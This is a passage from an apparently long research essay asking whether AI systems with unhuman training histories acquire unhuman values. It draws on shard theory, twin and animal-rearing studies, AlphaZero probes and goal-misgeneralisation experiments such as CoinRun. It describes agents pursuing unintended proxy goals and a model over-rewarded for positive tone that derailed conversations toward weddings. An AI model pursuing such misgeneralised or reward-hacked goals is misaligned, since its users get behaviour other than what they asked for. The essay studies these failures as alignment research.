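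Pope drew more optimistic conclusions in the AXRP interview. Pope agrees that a mind's history shapes its values, and argues that the best way to give an AI human values is to copy the process that produces them in people. Pope compares this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly, but a person who paints a copy may also capture the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint without thinking to include them. Likewise, an AI that learned its values as people do might acquire important parts of human values that nobody has described.

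But Pope thinks developers are already doing something similar, because both a child and a language model learn mainly by prediction, with reinforcement directing what they have learned. Pope also cites studies in which researchers predicted people's brain activity from the internal activity of a language model processing the same text. These predictions were much better than ones based on an untrained network. This is evidence that people and language models represent language in similar ways, but the studies did not test whether they have similar motives. Pope was also describing models that got "a little bit of RL" after pretraining. Leading models now get much more, so their training may resemble a human childhood less than it did in 2023.

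Pope also thinks values are less sensitive to experience than one might expect. Blind people have much the same moral values as sighted people, even though their brains receive very different information and evolution probably did little to prepare the brain for blindness. This is evidence against a simple version of the coupling argument, in which any large change to a learner's experiences makes its values strange. But blindness leaves most of a human history unchanged, since blind and sighted people have similar reward circuits and grow up in the same families and cultures.

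In the interview, Pope was also sceptical of the orthogonality thesis and doubted that any method exists for giving an AI an arbitrary goal. Pope thinks people arrived at the thesis through introspection and theories that did not anticipate modern neural networks. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why introspection would be a bad guide if brains and neural networks are so similar. Pope answered that introspection can at best reveal what a mind is like after it has learned, not what different kinds of training would have produced. This is a reasonable objection to claims about what designers can achieve, but it does not affect Bostrom's claim about which minds are possible, because that claim does not depend on training.

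Shard theory supports the claim that prediction and reinforcement can produce real values, since they do so in people. Pope does not think that the theory alone shows that AI systems will have good values. Some people are evil, so a theory that ruled out evil values would be wrong about humans.

### A planner that many shards share

The premise that reward strengthens a skill and an attraction together is most convincing for simple habits. When a baby grabs a juice pouch on sight, its skill at getting juice and its attraction to juice are almost the same thing. But an older child can use one general planning ability to get juice, find a toy or visit a friend. In Pope and Turner's theory, shards influence which plans the child makes, but each shard does not need its own planner. Success at any of these tasks can improve the planner for all of them.

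If so, skills and values could separate again. The planner would be like the search in a game-playing program, and the shards would be like the evaluation function, which programmers can replace while keeping the search. Two children might learn to plan in much the same way but want different things. Ordinary shards might also direct an AI's very strange planner.

In *Value Formation*, which starts from ideas similar to Pope and Turner's, Thane Ruthenis describes such a planner and calls it general-purpose search. It takes a model of the world and a desired state of some part of it, and returns actions that would bring that state about. Ruthenis adds that good ways of playing chess are the same whatever a player's reasons for wanting to win. On this view, a difficult task can force agents with different values to use the same methods, so the methods would reveal little about the values.

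Shards may share more circuitry in some systems than in others. Udell describes two extremes. If all shards use the same circuits for recognising things, the agent has a single model of the world, which every shard uses. If each shard has its own circuits, it also has its own concepts, which guide behaviour only while that shard is active. Skills and values should be more tightly coupled in the second kind of agent, where each shard's way of seeing the world is tied to its own motivations. The Sokoban network described earlier has a planner with the goal built in, but it had only one task to learn. A network with many tasks would benefit more from keeping the planner and the goal separate.

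Even a shared planner may not be neutral about goals. Pope thinks that values affect both which plans occur to people and how they choose among them. Someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building will think of firefighters rescuing her, but not of an explosion throwing her body clear, although this would also get her out. Their values have affected the search for plans before they compare any. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz makes the related argument that the values of people and other animals are found partly in how their thought divides up the possibilities, as well as in explicit estimates of how good things are. A forager who sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, for example, has a concern for safety built into the categories.

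If Pope and Aronowitz are right, some differences in method are also differences in values. A model that divided up possibilities in an unhuman way might never consider plans that matter to people. But other differences in method need not be differences in values. A model that writes its reasoning in unreadable shorthand could still consider the same plans as a person and rank them in the same order.

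Shard theory also implies that coupling might appear in some situations and not in others, because it holds that shards become active in situations like those that built them. A model whose training was strange in programming but ordinary in conversation might have odd methods and odd aims when writing code, but neither when giving advice. Researchers who compared its programming methods with its moral opinions could miss the connection. They would need to measure methods and aims in the same kind of situation.

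### Ordinary goals from unusual histories

The coupling argument also assumes that an unusual training history will reward unusual outcomes, but often it won't. Suppose a cleaning robot has six arms, senses its surroundings by radar, and learns from the combined experience of a thousand copies. Its history is very unhuman, and the way it moves around a kitchen probably would be too. But if its trainer rewards it for clean plates, it may end up wanting clean plates. Another robot, with two arms and ordinary cameras, might learn by watching people but earn reward for arranging plates in spirals. It might move just as a person would while pursuing a goal that no person has.

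Both robots have unusual histories, but one has a strange method and the other a strange goal. A group made up equally of these two kinds would show the opposite of coupling, which requires the unusual features that affect methods to occur together with those that affect values. They may well occur together in AI training, where both come from the same developers and automated tasks, but the theory of reinforcement doesn't guarantee it.

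A learner's concepts limit what it can come to value. Udell points out that a network cannot have a shard for an alien concept it does not represent. This fits Carlsmith's view that a model's motives form from the concepts it has learned.

Rewarding an ordinary thing does not guarantee an ordinary value either, because reward rarely strengthens only one computation. Udell describes a crude procedure the brain might use, which strengthens everything that became active in the past 30 seconds and leaves out whatever was already active. This would also strengthen a lot of irrelevant activity. Most accidental movements would not lead to reward again and would fade, or survive as tics. But anything the learner can recognise that regularly helps it get reward would gain some lasting influence. One reward could therefore create many values, including some the trainer never had in mind.

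Pope gave an odd example of this in the AXRP interview. Trainers had rewarded a language model too heavily for producing text with a positive tone, and it began turning conversations toward wedding parties. If it could not find a way to do this, it would mark the end of the document and start a new one about a wedding. Rewarding cheerfulness and liking weddings are both ordinary, but no cheerful person behaves like this. The model had acquired a peculiar aim and a peculiar way of achieving it from the same rewards, as the coupling argument would predict. However, this is only one case, and Pope told the story to illustrate a different point, that a model which pursues one thing in every context is not much use.

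### What reflection could change

People also change their values by thinking, whereas the argument so far has treated values as the direct result of rewards. *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits well with research on conditioning, but argues that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less local. Filan, who is vegan, raised a similar point with Pope. Filan avoids meat because of abstract beliefs, even though it tastes good. Pope suggested that people learn to prefer consistent beliefs, and that this leads some of them to extend their moral concern from humans to animals. If so, a general habit of thought can change a person's response to a food without any bad experience of eating it.

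This kind of influence could strengthen or weaken the connection between method and values. A person with an unusual way of reasoning might reach unusual moral conclusions. But reasoning could also correct odd preferences from an odd upbringing, making the person's values more ordinary.

*Value Formation* describes how this might happen in an AI. Ruthenis begins with an agent that has only heuristics, rules that recommend an action when some part of the world looks a certain way. These work reasonably well, but the environment is too complicated for fixed rules, so training also builds general-purpose search. Ruthenis thinks training will not direct this search straight at reward, because that would bypass the heuristics and lose the knowledge they contain. The loss would make the agent worse, and training works by small improvements.

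At first, the heuristics control the search. They can set the problems it works on, as when pain makes someone think only about how to stop it. They can also steer it away from some plans, as fear does, or override its conclusions. Meanwhile, the search starts to reveal what the heuristics are for. Ruthenis gives the example of someone who hears a crunching noise in a forest at night and feels alarmed. This person could reflect on the alarm, realise that it helps prevent ambushes, and look for other ways to avoid them, such as watching for movement in the grass. Further reflection might show that avoiding ambushes and escaping from fights are both ways of staying alive. The person could then pursue that goal in places where the original alarm would be useless.

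Ruthenis calls this process value compilation and expects it to continue until the agent has combined its many goals into one. An agent with conflicting goals would undo its own work, lose time settling conflicts and do badly in unfamiliar places. If this is right, the heuristics that training builds first are only a rough guide to an agent's final values. Two agents might start with very different heuristics and interpret them as serving the same purpose, which would weaken coupling. Two agents with similar heuristics might also interpret them differently because they had different concepts. That would create a new form of coupling, in which an agent's way of thinking helps determine what it ends up wanting.

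Turner replied that much of this was doubtful, and saw no reason why the search should gradually take control from the heuristics, as Ruthenis assumes it will. Turner thinks planning probably develops because heuristics learn to use it, so the heuristics would direct it from the start. Turner also doubts that most human caring comes from working out a single system of norms. People have broad concerns, such as going home or making others happy, which already influence their plans in many situations and should survive a move to a new environment. On this view, an agent's early values would mostly last, and its training history would remain good evidence of what it wants.

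Ruthenis answered that training itself would favour unification, so the shards would not have to motivate it. An agent with one suitable goal could build whatever habits a new environment required, while an agent with only a collection of habits might go wrong there. Neither side had an experiment that could settle this. Whether training produces a unified goal also depends on how varied and difficult the training environment is, since fixed habits are enough in a simple environment.

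Udell proposes something between these views, in which the larger shards reach a compromise. Someone who dislikes their own egotism might turn down a place at a prestigious law school because they expect life there to make it worse. Their other values have then kept the egotism from being reinforced. Values that form early can protect themselves this way, so the order of training matters. Pope is more doubtful about order. In a note added to the interview, Pope cites research in which image classifiers with different designs learned to recognise images in much the same order, and concludes that learning is not very delicate. But unlike the person in Udell's example, those classifiers could not choose what they learned from.

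Udell suggests that moral philosophy is also a form of compromise. A person looks for one rule that fits all their moral intuitions. Many rules might fit, and they could give different answers in every case the intuitions don't cover. An agent with ordinary values could therefore adopt a rule that fits all of them and still leads to very strange choices in new situations. Its unhuman values would then have come from reflection, without any unusual reward.

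The compromise might also not last. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents* raises the concern that a shard that pursues its aims more strategically than the rest could eventually take control. A model with a hundred ordinary shards and one strange one could then end up with strange values if the strange one were the best at long-term planning. Pope once expected shards to make every trade that would benefit them, so that the agent would behave as if it had one consistent goal. Pope now thinks this would take far too much computation, because the agent would have to predict every situation it might face and how strongly each shard would matter there.

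## Evidence from humans and other animals

Shard theory began as an account of people, so people and other animals are a natural place to test it. Their inborn drives act roughly as a reward function, and their upbringing supplies the experiences. The two usually come together, but not always. An adopted child has one family's genes but grows up in another's home, and a hand-raised wolf has a wolf's drives but a dog's surroundings. A strange upbringing should produce strange values if values mostly follow experience, but should matter less than what the learner finds rewarding if they mostly follow the reward function.

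### How experience creates a value

Experience can make a learner want something new. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) describes an experiment in which rats saw a visual cue before getting sugar water. The researchers then put the rats off sugar water by giving it to them with a chemical that made them sick. The rats still pressed a lever repeatedly to see the cue, although no sugar water followed. They had come to want the cue, originally a sign of food, for its own sake.

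Children can also acquire a value by watching others. In another experiment that Rigoli and Lennon describe, getting a plastic disc for correct answers did not improve the performance of children aged three to five. After the children watched others receive discs during a task, the prospect of a disc did improve their performance, presumably because they had come to want what other children seemed to want.

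Both effects depended on something inborn. Rats like sugar without learning to, and children have a strong tendency to imitate. Rigoli and Lennon assume that such innate incentives are the same in every culture and that cultures differ in the incentives people acquire. On this view, experience determines which particular things someone values, but inborn drives determine which experiences can have that effect.

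### Twins and adopted children

Twin studies estimate how much genes and family homes contribute to the differences between people. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose that genes account for a share $h^2$ of the differences in some trait and the twins' common environment accounts for $c^2$. In the simplest model, the correlation between identical twins is $r_I = h^2 + c^2$ and the correlation between fraternal twins is $r_F = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + c^2$. Subtracting one from the other gives

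$$h^2 = 2(r_I - r_F), \qquad c^2 = 2r_F - r_I$$

The rest, $1 - r_I$, is the "nonshared environment", which covers whatever makes even identical twins differ.

Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, studied 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, 388 of their mothers and 249 of their fathers. Participants read short descriptions of people, such as someone who likes taking risks, and rated how similar they themselves were to each one. For self-direction, which means wanting to make one's own decisions, the correlation was 0.38 for identical twins and 0.19 for fraternal twins of the same sex. Applying the standard twin-study formulas to these correlations gives a heritability of 38% and no effect of the shared environment. The paper's fuller model, which included the parents, put heritability at 39%.

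Averaged over eight values, the differences between children broke down as follows.

| Source of differences | Share | Share after correcting for unreliable measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 26% | 37% |
| Parents' values, passed on through the environment | 1% | 1% |
| Other environment that twins share | 7% | 10% |
| Overlap between parents' genes and the home they provide | 1% | 2% |
| Nonshared environment | 65% | 50% |

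The averages hide large differences between values, such as heritability of 47% for achievement but zero for security. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all published twin studies of values, found that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on most values. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, and the shared environment usually mattered less. But *Values in middle childhood* found no genetic influence on children's openness to change and attributed 19% of the differences to the shared environment.

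Findings on personality are similar. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Genomics*, put the heritability of personality traits at 30–60% and report that growing up in the same home typically makes people no more alike. Studies that measure DNA directly can so far attribute only about 10% of the differences to common genetic variants. Part of the gap may come from rare variants and short, unreliable questionnaires. Comparing siblings provides a check on these studies, because chance decides which of a parent's two gene copies each child receives, much as in a randomised experiment. For the main personality traits, sibling comparisons give nearly the same results as comparisons of unrelated people.

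Adoption studies find larger effects of upbringing on some political commitments. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* examined 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. Parents influenced most of the seven attitudes through both genes and environment. Genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism, while the environment parents provided mattered most for political orientation and egalitarianism. In Sweden, *It Runs in the Family* found that having a parent who had run for office raised a person's chance of running by 5 percentage points, compared with a baseline of 2.27%. Upbringing and factors before birth contributed about equally. Perhaps upbringing influences which causes someone takes up more than it influences how much they care about achievement or independence in general.

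### What heritability does and does not mean

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. It does not measure how much of any one person's trait came from genes. Genes cause people to grow two feet, for example, but the heritability of having two feet is close to zero because most people who lack a foot lost it in an accident. Similarly, a desire for company could be completely inborn and have no heritability if everyone had it equally.

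Fuentes and Bird (2022) call heritability a correlational measure, not a measure of nature against nurture. Heritability can change even when genes do not. If a country gave all its children equally good food, the heritability of height would rise because one environmental cause of height differences would disappear. Genes can also act through the environment. Schwaba and colleagues report that people with a genetic tendency toward openness were more likely to live in cosmopolitan neighbourhoods by midlife, which may have made them more open still. A standard twin study would usually count this environmental influence as a genetic effect.

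"Shared environment" means only the influences that make children in the same home more alike, beyond what their genes explain. If a strict father makes one child obedient and another rebellious, his influence counts as nonshared. *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* points out that the nonshared category includes measurement error and random biological events as well as personal experience. Twin estimates assume that identical twins' environments are no more similar than those of fraternal twins.

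A twin study cannot detect the effect of anything that all its families have in common, and this is its most important limitation for questions about unusual training histories. Every child in the German study had human carers, learned a language and lived among other people. Even if differences between such homes have only a small effect, that is not evidence that a child could do without carers, language or other people.

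### Miller's criticism of shard theory

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that behaviour genetics contradicts shard theory, in particular its assumption that the cortex begins with little built-in knowledge, which he considers close to a "blank slate" view of the mind. Studies have found genetic influences on preferences in food and romantic partners, and on moral, religious and political values. Miller puts the heritability of political values at about 40%. He sees the same pattern in other species, where a meta-analysis of 476 estimates of the heritability of behaviour found an average of 24%.

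Miller also thinks shard theory implies that genes have most of their effects before birth, and that heritability should therefore fall as experience accumulates. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and some heritable values, such as preferences in partners, appear only after puberty. He also cites brain-imaging evidence that genes influence wiring throughout the cortex, as well as in the deeper regions that generate rewards.

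Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Schwaba and colleagues report that the heritability of personality falls with age, so the opposite trend for intelligence may not apply to values. Miller also calls the effect of the shared environment typically negligible, citing a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies of 17,804 traits. But *Missing compared to what?* reports that the meta-analysis found an average shared-environment effect of 17%, alongside an average heritability of 49%.

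Pope and Turner replied that their theory concerns how genes influence values and does not predict a particular level of heritability. They argued that each person learns a concept such as death, probably in different brain cells, so genes cannot specify in advance which cells to link to fear. Miller answered that genes only need to build a brain that reliably comes to avoid danger in normal surroundings, which they can do without specifying where the concept is stored. Turner agreed that evolution has shaped people in this way.

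The remaining dispute is partly about what heritability can show. Turner gives the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable even though evolution is unlikely to have built any mathematics into the brain. Genes might instead affect how well certain brain regions learn. Playing basketball may be heritable largely because height is. A learned value could likewise be heritable because genes affect what a person enjoys or encounters. Miller's evidence is therefore a problem for any theory in which genes play almost no role, but not for one in which they influence learning. It also counts against predicting someone's values from their upbringing alone.

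### Byrnes's account of learned values

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, accepts both that personality is heritable and that people learn their values through reinforcement. His picture of the brain resembles shard theory's. As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes it, a mostly hardwired steering system produces reward signals that shape a learning system. People who inherit different steering systems will therefore tend to learn different values.

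Why do parents, who control so much of a child's life, not have a larger lasting effect? Byrnes's first answer is that people keep learning after childhood. A child learns to behave in ways that feel good around its parents, then does the same with friends and later with colleagues. People try many ways of living and tend to keep those that suit them. But some things acquired in childhood, such as regional accents and some phobias, can last a lifetime.

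His second answer is that parents control only a small part of a child's rewards. If a child enjoys thinking defiant thoughts, each one is immediately rewarding, and the child might have 3,000 of them a day. Praise might come only a few times a day, possibly while the child is thinking about something else, and the child might not enjoy it.

Byrnes's account can also explain why the heritability of some traits rises with age. Someone with a temperament suited to authoritarian politics cannot adopt those views before hearing about them, which may take years for a sheltered child.

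A little genetic evidence fits the theory. Schwaba and colleagues discuss two genes linked to personality, CADM2 and FOXP2, which help connections between brain cells change, and suggest that these genes may affect how people learn from rewards. But the genes could affect how quickly people learn without affecting what they find rewarding. Nobody has written down the human reward function, and Byrnes says he does not know what sort of inborn reward would make defiance or authoritarianism appealing. Without a specified reward function, the theory can explain almost any stable difference between people after the fact.

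Learning also may not converge on what the reward function favors, because a person can try only a few of the many possible ways to live, and early experience affects which ones they try. The adoption study of political attitudes found that the childhood home still had effects in people over 30, which suggests that later experience does not always erase those effects.

### Two imaginary machines

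Byrnes imagines a programmer who builds a brain-like machine with an innate drive to predict stock prices correctly. If a kind family raised the machine as their own child, it would probably learn their language and many of their concepts, and might plan much as they do. But it would find their affection rewarding only if that affection helped it predict prices. As it explored, it should come to care more about price charts and less about the family, so its values would be unhuman despite its brain-like design and human upbringing.

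If a machine with humanlike curiosity and drives for company and approval were trained in a data centre among thousands of copies of itself, it might solve problems in ways no person would. According to Byrnes's account, it should still develop human kinds of values, such as wanting companionship and respect, though perhaps from other copies and for odd achievements.

These machines mix human and unhuman features, as the two kitchen robots described earlier do, so Byrnes's account does not guarantee coupling either. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to have radically unhuman motives unless researchers work to prevent it. Such a system would learn much as people do but have very different motives, which is closer to what the independence position predicts.

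Unlike parents, developers can set the reward function directly and apply it millions of times. They can also stop training whenever they like, so an AI might keep early habits that a person would have lost after decades of trying other things. If so, experiences and their order could matter more for a machine than twin studies suggest they do for people.

### Chimpanzees in human homes

Raising different species in the same way keeps the upbringing fairly constant while the inherited drives differ. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took an infant chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son, Donald. In *The Ape and the Child* (1933), they reported that Gua at first responded to spoken requests better than Donald did. She never learned to speak, and Donald began to imitate her food calls.

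Keith and Catherine Hayes raised another chimpanzee, Viki, from infancy in the late 1940s. After years of training she could say about four words. When she sorted photographs of people and animals, she put her own picture with the people and her chimpanzee father's with the animals. Her upbringing seems to have affected how she classified herself, but the sorting task does not show whether she shared the family's values.

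Freeman and Ross (2014) later studied a larger group of 60 captive chimpanzees, including former pets and performers, and found that those with less early contact with other chimpanzees groomed companions less often later in life. Grooming is central to chimpanzee friendships, so upbringing had apparently weakened a normal social interest, which is different from replacing it with a human one. The famous home-raised chimpanzees are individual cases, recorded by people who were fond of them, and their failure to speak may be due more to poor control over their voices than to a lack of interest in talking.

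### Wolves and dogs raised by hand

To compare wolves and dogs, Gácsi and colleagues (2005) had human caregivers raise 13 wolf pups and 11 dog pups individually. At four and five weeks old, the pups chose between pairs of options such as a feeding bottle, another pup and a familiar person. The two species chose similarly, except that the five-week-old dogs preferred their caregiver to an unfamiliar adult dog. But the dogs wagged their tails and looked at people's faces more than the wolves did, and the wolves were more likely to avoid people or behave aggressively.

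Topál and colleagues, in *Attachment to Humans* (2005), tested hand-raised dog and wolf pups at 16 weeks with a procedure that psychologists use on human infants, in which the caregiver and a stranger take turns leaving the room and coming back. The dogs treated the two people differently in ways that suggested attachment to the caregiver, but the wolves did not. Hansen Wheat and colleagues (2022) got a different result with 10 wolves and 12 dogs that they had raised under identical conditions. At 23 weeks, the wolves, like the dogs, stayed closer to the familiar person than to the stranger. Wolves can therefore form an early bond with people given enough human contact, although dogs seem to do so more readily.

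Miklósi and colleagues (2003) gave dogs and hand-raised wolves a task they could solve, then made it impossible. The dogs soon looked back at the person nearby, while the wolves mostly kept trying by themselves. Dogs may use people to solve problems because they are more interested in people than wolves are. This is a modest example of method and motive varying together, though the difference came from thousands of years of domestication, since the animals had similar upbringings.

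### Children who grew up in institutions

Severe neglect is usually the furthest a human childhood gets from normal. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project studied 136 young children living in Romanian institutions, where a few staff looked after many children. Researchers randomly assigned half of them to foster families. At four and a half, the foster children had an average IQ of about 81, compared with 73 for those assigned to remain in institutions. At three and a half, about half of the foster children were securely attached to a carer, compared with fewer than a fifth of the others and about two-thirds of children who had never lived in an institution.

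Sonuga-Barke and colleagues (2017) followed 165 children adopted from Romania by British families, along with 52 adoptees from within Britain. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution mostly did as well as the British adoptees. Those who had spent longer there were more likely, even as young adults, to have trouble with attention and to be unusually ready to approach strangers. Many of them had low cognitive scores in childhood, but these had largely recovered by young adulthood. About a fifth of this group had no significant problems at any age tested.

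Neglect had thus affected both ability and social behaviour, as expected from the coupling argument. Thinking skills then recovered, while some unusual social behaviour persisted. The resulting values were not unhuman, though, because a child who approaches every stranger is still seeking human company. Neglect also differs from AI training in an important way, since it deprives a growing brain of stimulation, while AI training supplies enormous amounts of an unfamiliar kind.

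### Value priorities across cultures

Ordinary upbringings vary widely across cultures. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Bardi compared people's values in representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, then checked the results against samples of teachers in 56 countries and students in 54. On average, people almost everywhere gave high priority to benevolence (caring for those close to them), self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and low priority to power. Kandler and colleagues likewise found that power came last among both the German twins and their parents.

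Shared inborn drives could explain this agreement, but so could the demands of living in groups. Kandler and colleagues suggest that societies encourage benevolence because it helps them function and discourage the pursuit of power because it creates conflict. Any group that failed to do this might not last. Surveys cannot separate these explanations, because every society they cover consists of humans living in groups.

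People who broadly agree on values can still pursue very different things. Rigoli and Lennon use the example of French serfs in the Middle Ages, who could come to value obedience for its own sake through punishment by the local lord. A modern student might value security as highly as a serf did but look for it in a career. The questionnaires also cover only a fixed list of familiar values, so they would miss any that researchers had not thought to include.

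### How far the comparison extends

None of these learners had a reward function as unusual as an AI's might be. Even wolves and chimpanzees are social mammals that find food, play and companionship rewarding, and evolution shaped their drives alongside their ways of learning. People keep broadly human values across very different upbringings, but this may depend on a shared reward system that AI systems lack. If so, the evidence is less reassuring about the effects of unusual rewards than about those of unusual experiences.

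Twin studies also cover a narrow range of upbringings. If children's homes differed as much as a village differs from a data centre, the shared environment might account for far more of the variation than it does in these studies. Most of the studies measured values or abilities but not how people solved problems. They help to show where values come from, but provide little direct evidence about whether people who solve problems in unusual ways also tend to have unusual values.

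People may not acquire most of their values the way shard theory describes. The children who came to want plastic discs had learned by watching their peers, and Rigoli and Lennon treat such imitation as separate from reinforcement. Children also adopt some ideals because someone explains them. If people acquire many of their values through imitation and explanation, an agent that learns only from its own rewards could end up with much stranger values than any human upbringing has produced.

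## Experiments on small agents trained from scratch

A network that starts from random weights has none of the drives that people, wolves and chimpanzees inherit, and if it learns only by playing a game, it isn't exposed to human text either. These agents have the most clearly unhuman histories of any learners. Researchers also know exactly what they rewarded and can retrain the network with one thing changed. However, the agents can only learn to pursue things that their games contain, such as coins, corners and coloured shapes.

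### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, and Silver and colleagues found that it lost none of 100 games against Stockfish. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games have features that human games lack. The researchers extracted new chess concepts from the network, then had four of the world's top grandmasters study example positions to see whether people could learn the concepts.

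AlphaZero's openings also developed differently from human ones. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, compared them with five centuries of recorded human games. In the oldest games, White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players gradually took up other moves. AlphaZero at first chose about equally among all twenty possible first moves, then came to favour a few. The unpredictability of the first move, measured in bits, rose from 0.33 to 1.87 in human play by the end of the twentieth century. In three training runs of AlphaZero, it fell from 4.32 to between 2.76 and 3.02.

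McGrath and colleagues nevertheless found many human ideas inside the network. They scored positions from 100,000 human games on many chess concepts, such as king safety. They then tried to predict these scores using a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. If the prediction works on new positions, the network holds the information in a form that is easy to read. Halfway through the network, a probe accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. Another probe predicted quite accurately whether the opponent was threatening checkmate.

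As AlphaZero trained, the weight its evaluations gave each piece also approached the conventional value that chess teachers use. The researchers estimated these weights by predicting the evaluations from the number of pieces on each side. Piece counts mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, noticed a similar order in games between earlier and later versions of AlphaZero before he had seen these measurements.

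A probe cannot show that the network uses a concept, because the probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with that concept. Some human concepts, many of them about pawns, were also hard to find. But the results are good evidence that an unhuman training history can produce a partly human-like method. The rules of chess make a queen more useful than a pawn for any player, so very different learners can discover this.

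AlphaZero is much weaker evidence about values. Its designers built both the search and the training around the result of the game, so the aim of winning comes mostly from the design. Every copy has the same aim, so we can't check whether copies with stranger methods have stranger aims. AlphaZero does show that a system with a very unusual history and a partly unusual method can have an aim that millions of people share. There is still a small difference from human players. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* points out that AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions assuming perfect play. A human player might prefer a risky move that a particular opponent is likely to misjudge.

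When several moves serve the aim equally well, chance can determine which one an agent learns to prefer. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines chance events such as the network's initial weights. Against the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, two runs gave one defence probabilities of 93% and 89%, while the other two gave a different defence 89% and 86%. The defences are about equally good, so game results gave training little basis for favouring either. In other games, rewards can similarly fail to distinguish between goals.

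### Goals that earn the same reward

Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

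The reward function was correct, but during training, moving right had always earned the same reward as going to the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that could only move or jump to the right got it in 55.50%, so most of the agent's successes were probably accidental.

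Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or just going right by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic guides learning but does not choose the trained agent's actions, so going right is the better candidate for what the agent valued.

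A small change in an agent's training experience was enough to change its goal, even though the reward function stayed the same. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. The later paper *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of each level learned to find coins anywhere in a level.

In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. The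 agent had learned to pursue keys for their own sake rather than as a means to reward, much as the rats described earlier came to want a cue that had once signalled sugar water.

### The network that looked for cheese

If shard theory is right, a trained agent should pursue different things in different situations. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a study supervised by Alex Turner, examines a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues put it elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner.

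The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be that accurate. A formula based on three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese if the cheese was near the top-right corner or near the point where the paths separated. Straight-line distance from that point seemed to matter even after the formula accounted for the number of steps. An efficient planner would ignore straight-line distance, because the mouse cannot walk through walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby makes the mouse pursue it, as shard theory would predict, though they are less sure that straight-line distance has an effect than that walking distance does.

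They also found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the position of the cheese. Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in one of these channels, often sent the mouse to a place the researchers had chosen. This worked best near the mouse's usual route to the top right. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

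In the Sokoban network described earlier, the planner and the goal were hard to separate. Here, researchers could change the mouse's destination without retraining it, but this may not show that its planner and goal are independent. The edit may have changed the network's representation of where the cheese was without changing how strongly it pursued cheese, just as a false address would send someone to a different restaurant without changing their taste in food. In a related experiment, subtracting the activity that cheese normally caused often had the same effect as hiding the cheese.

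### Coloured shapes and two-stage training

These early experiments each varied only a few features of training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested whether an agent's goals could be predicted from its training, using many agents with systematically different histories. Each agent moved through 8-by-8 mazes and received a reward of 1 for reaching a particular object, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for every other step.

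The objects came in three colours and four shapes, making 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal. They then copied each agent and trained each copy further on one of eight red or black goals. Their main analysis covered 108 agents, made up of the 12 originals and 96 retrained copies. To test what the agents had learned to pursue, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one an agent reached first, if either. The tests added one colour and two shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 games with every pair.

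Brown and Young first checked whether these choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. They gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and assumed that

$$\Pr(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

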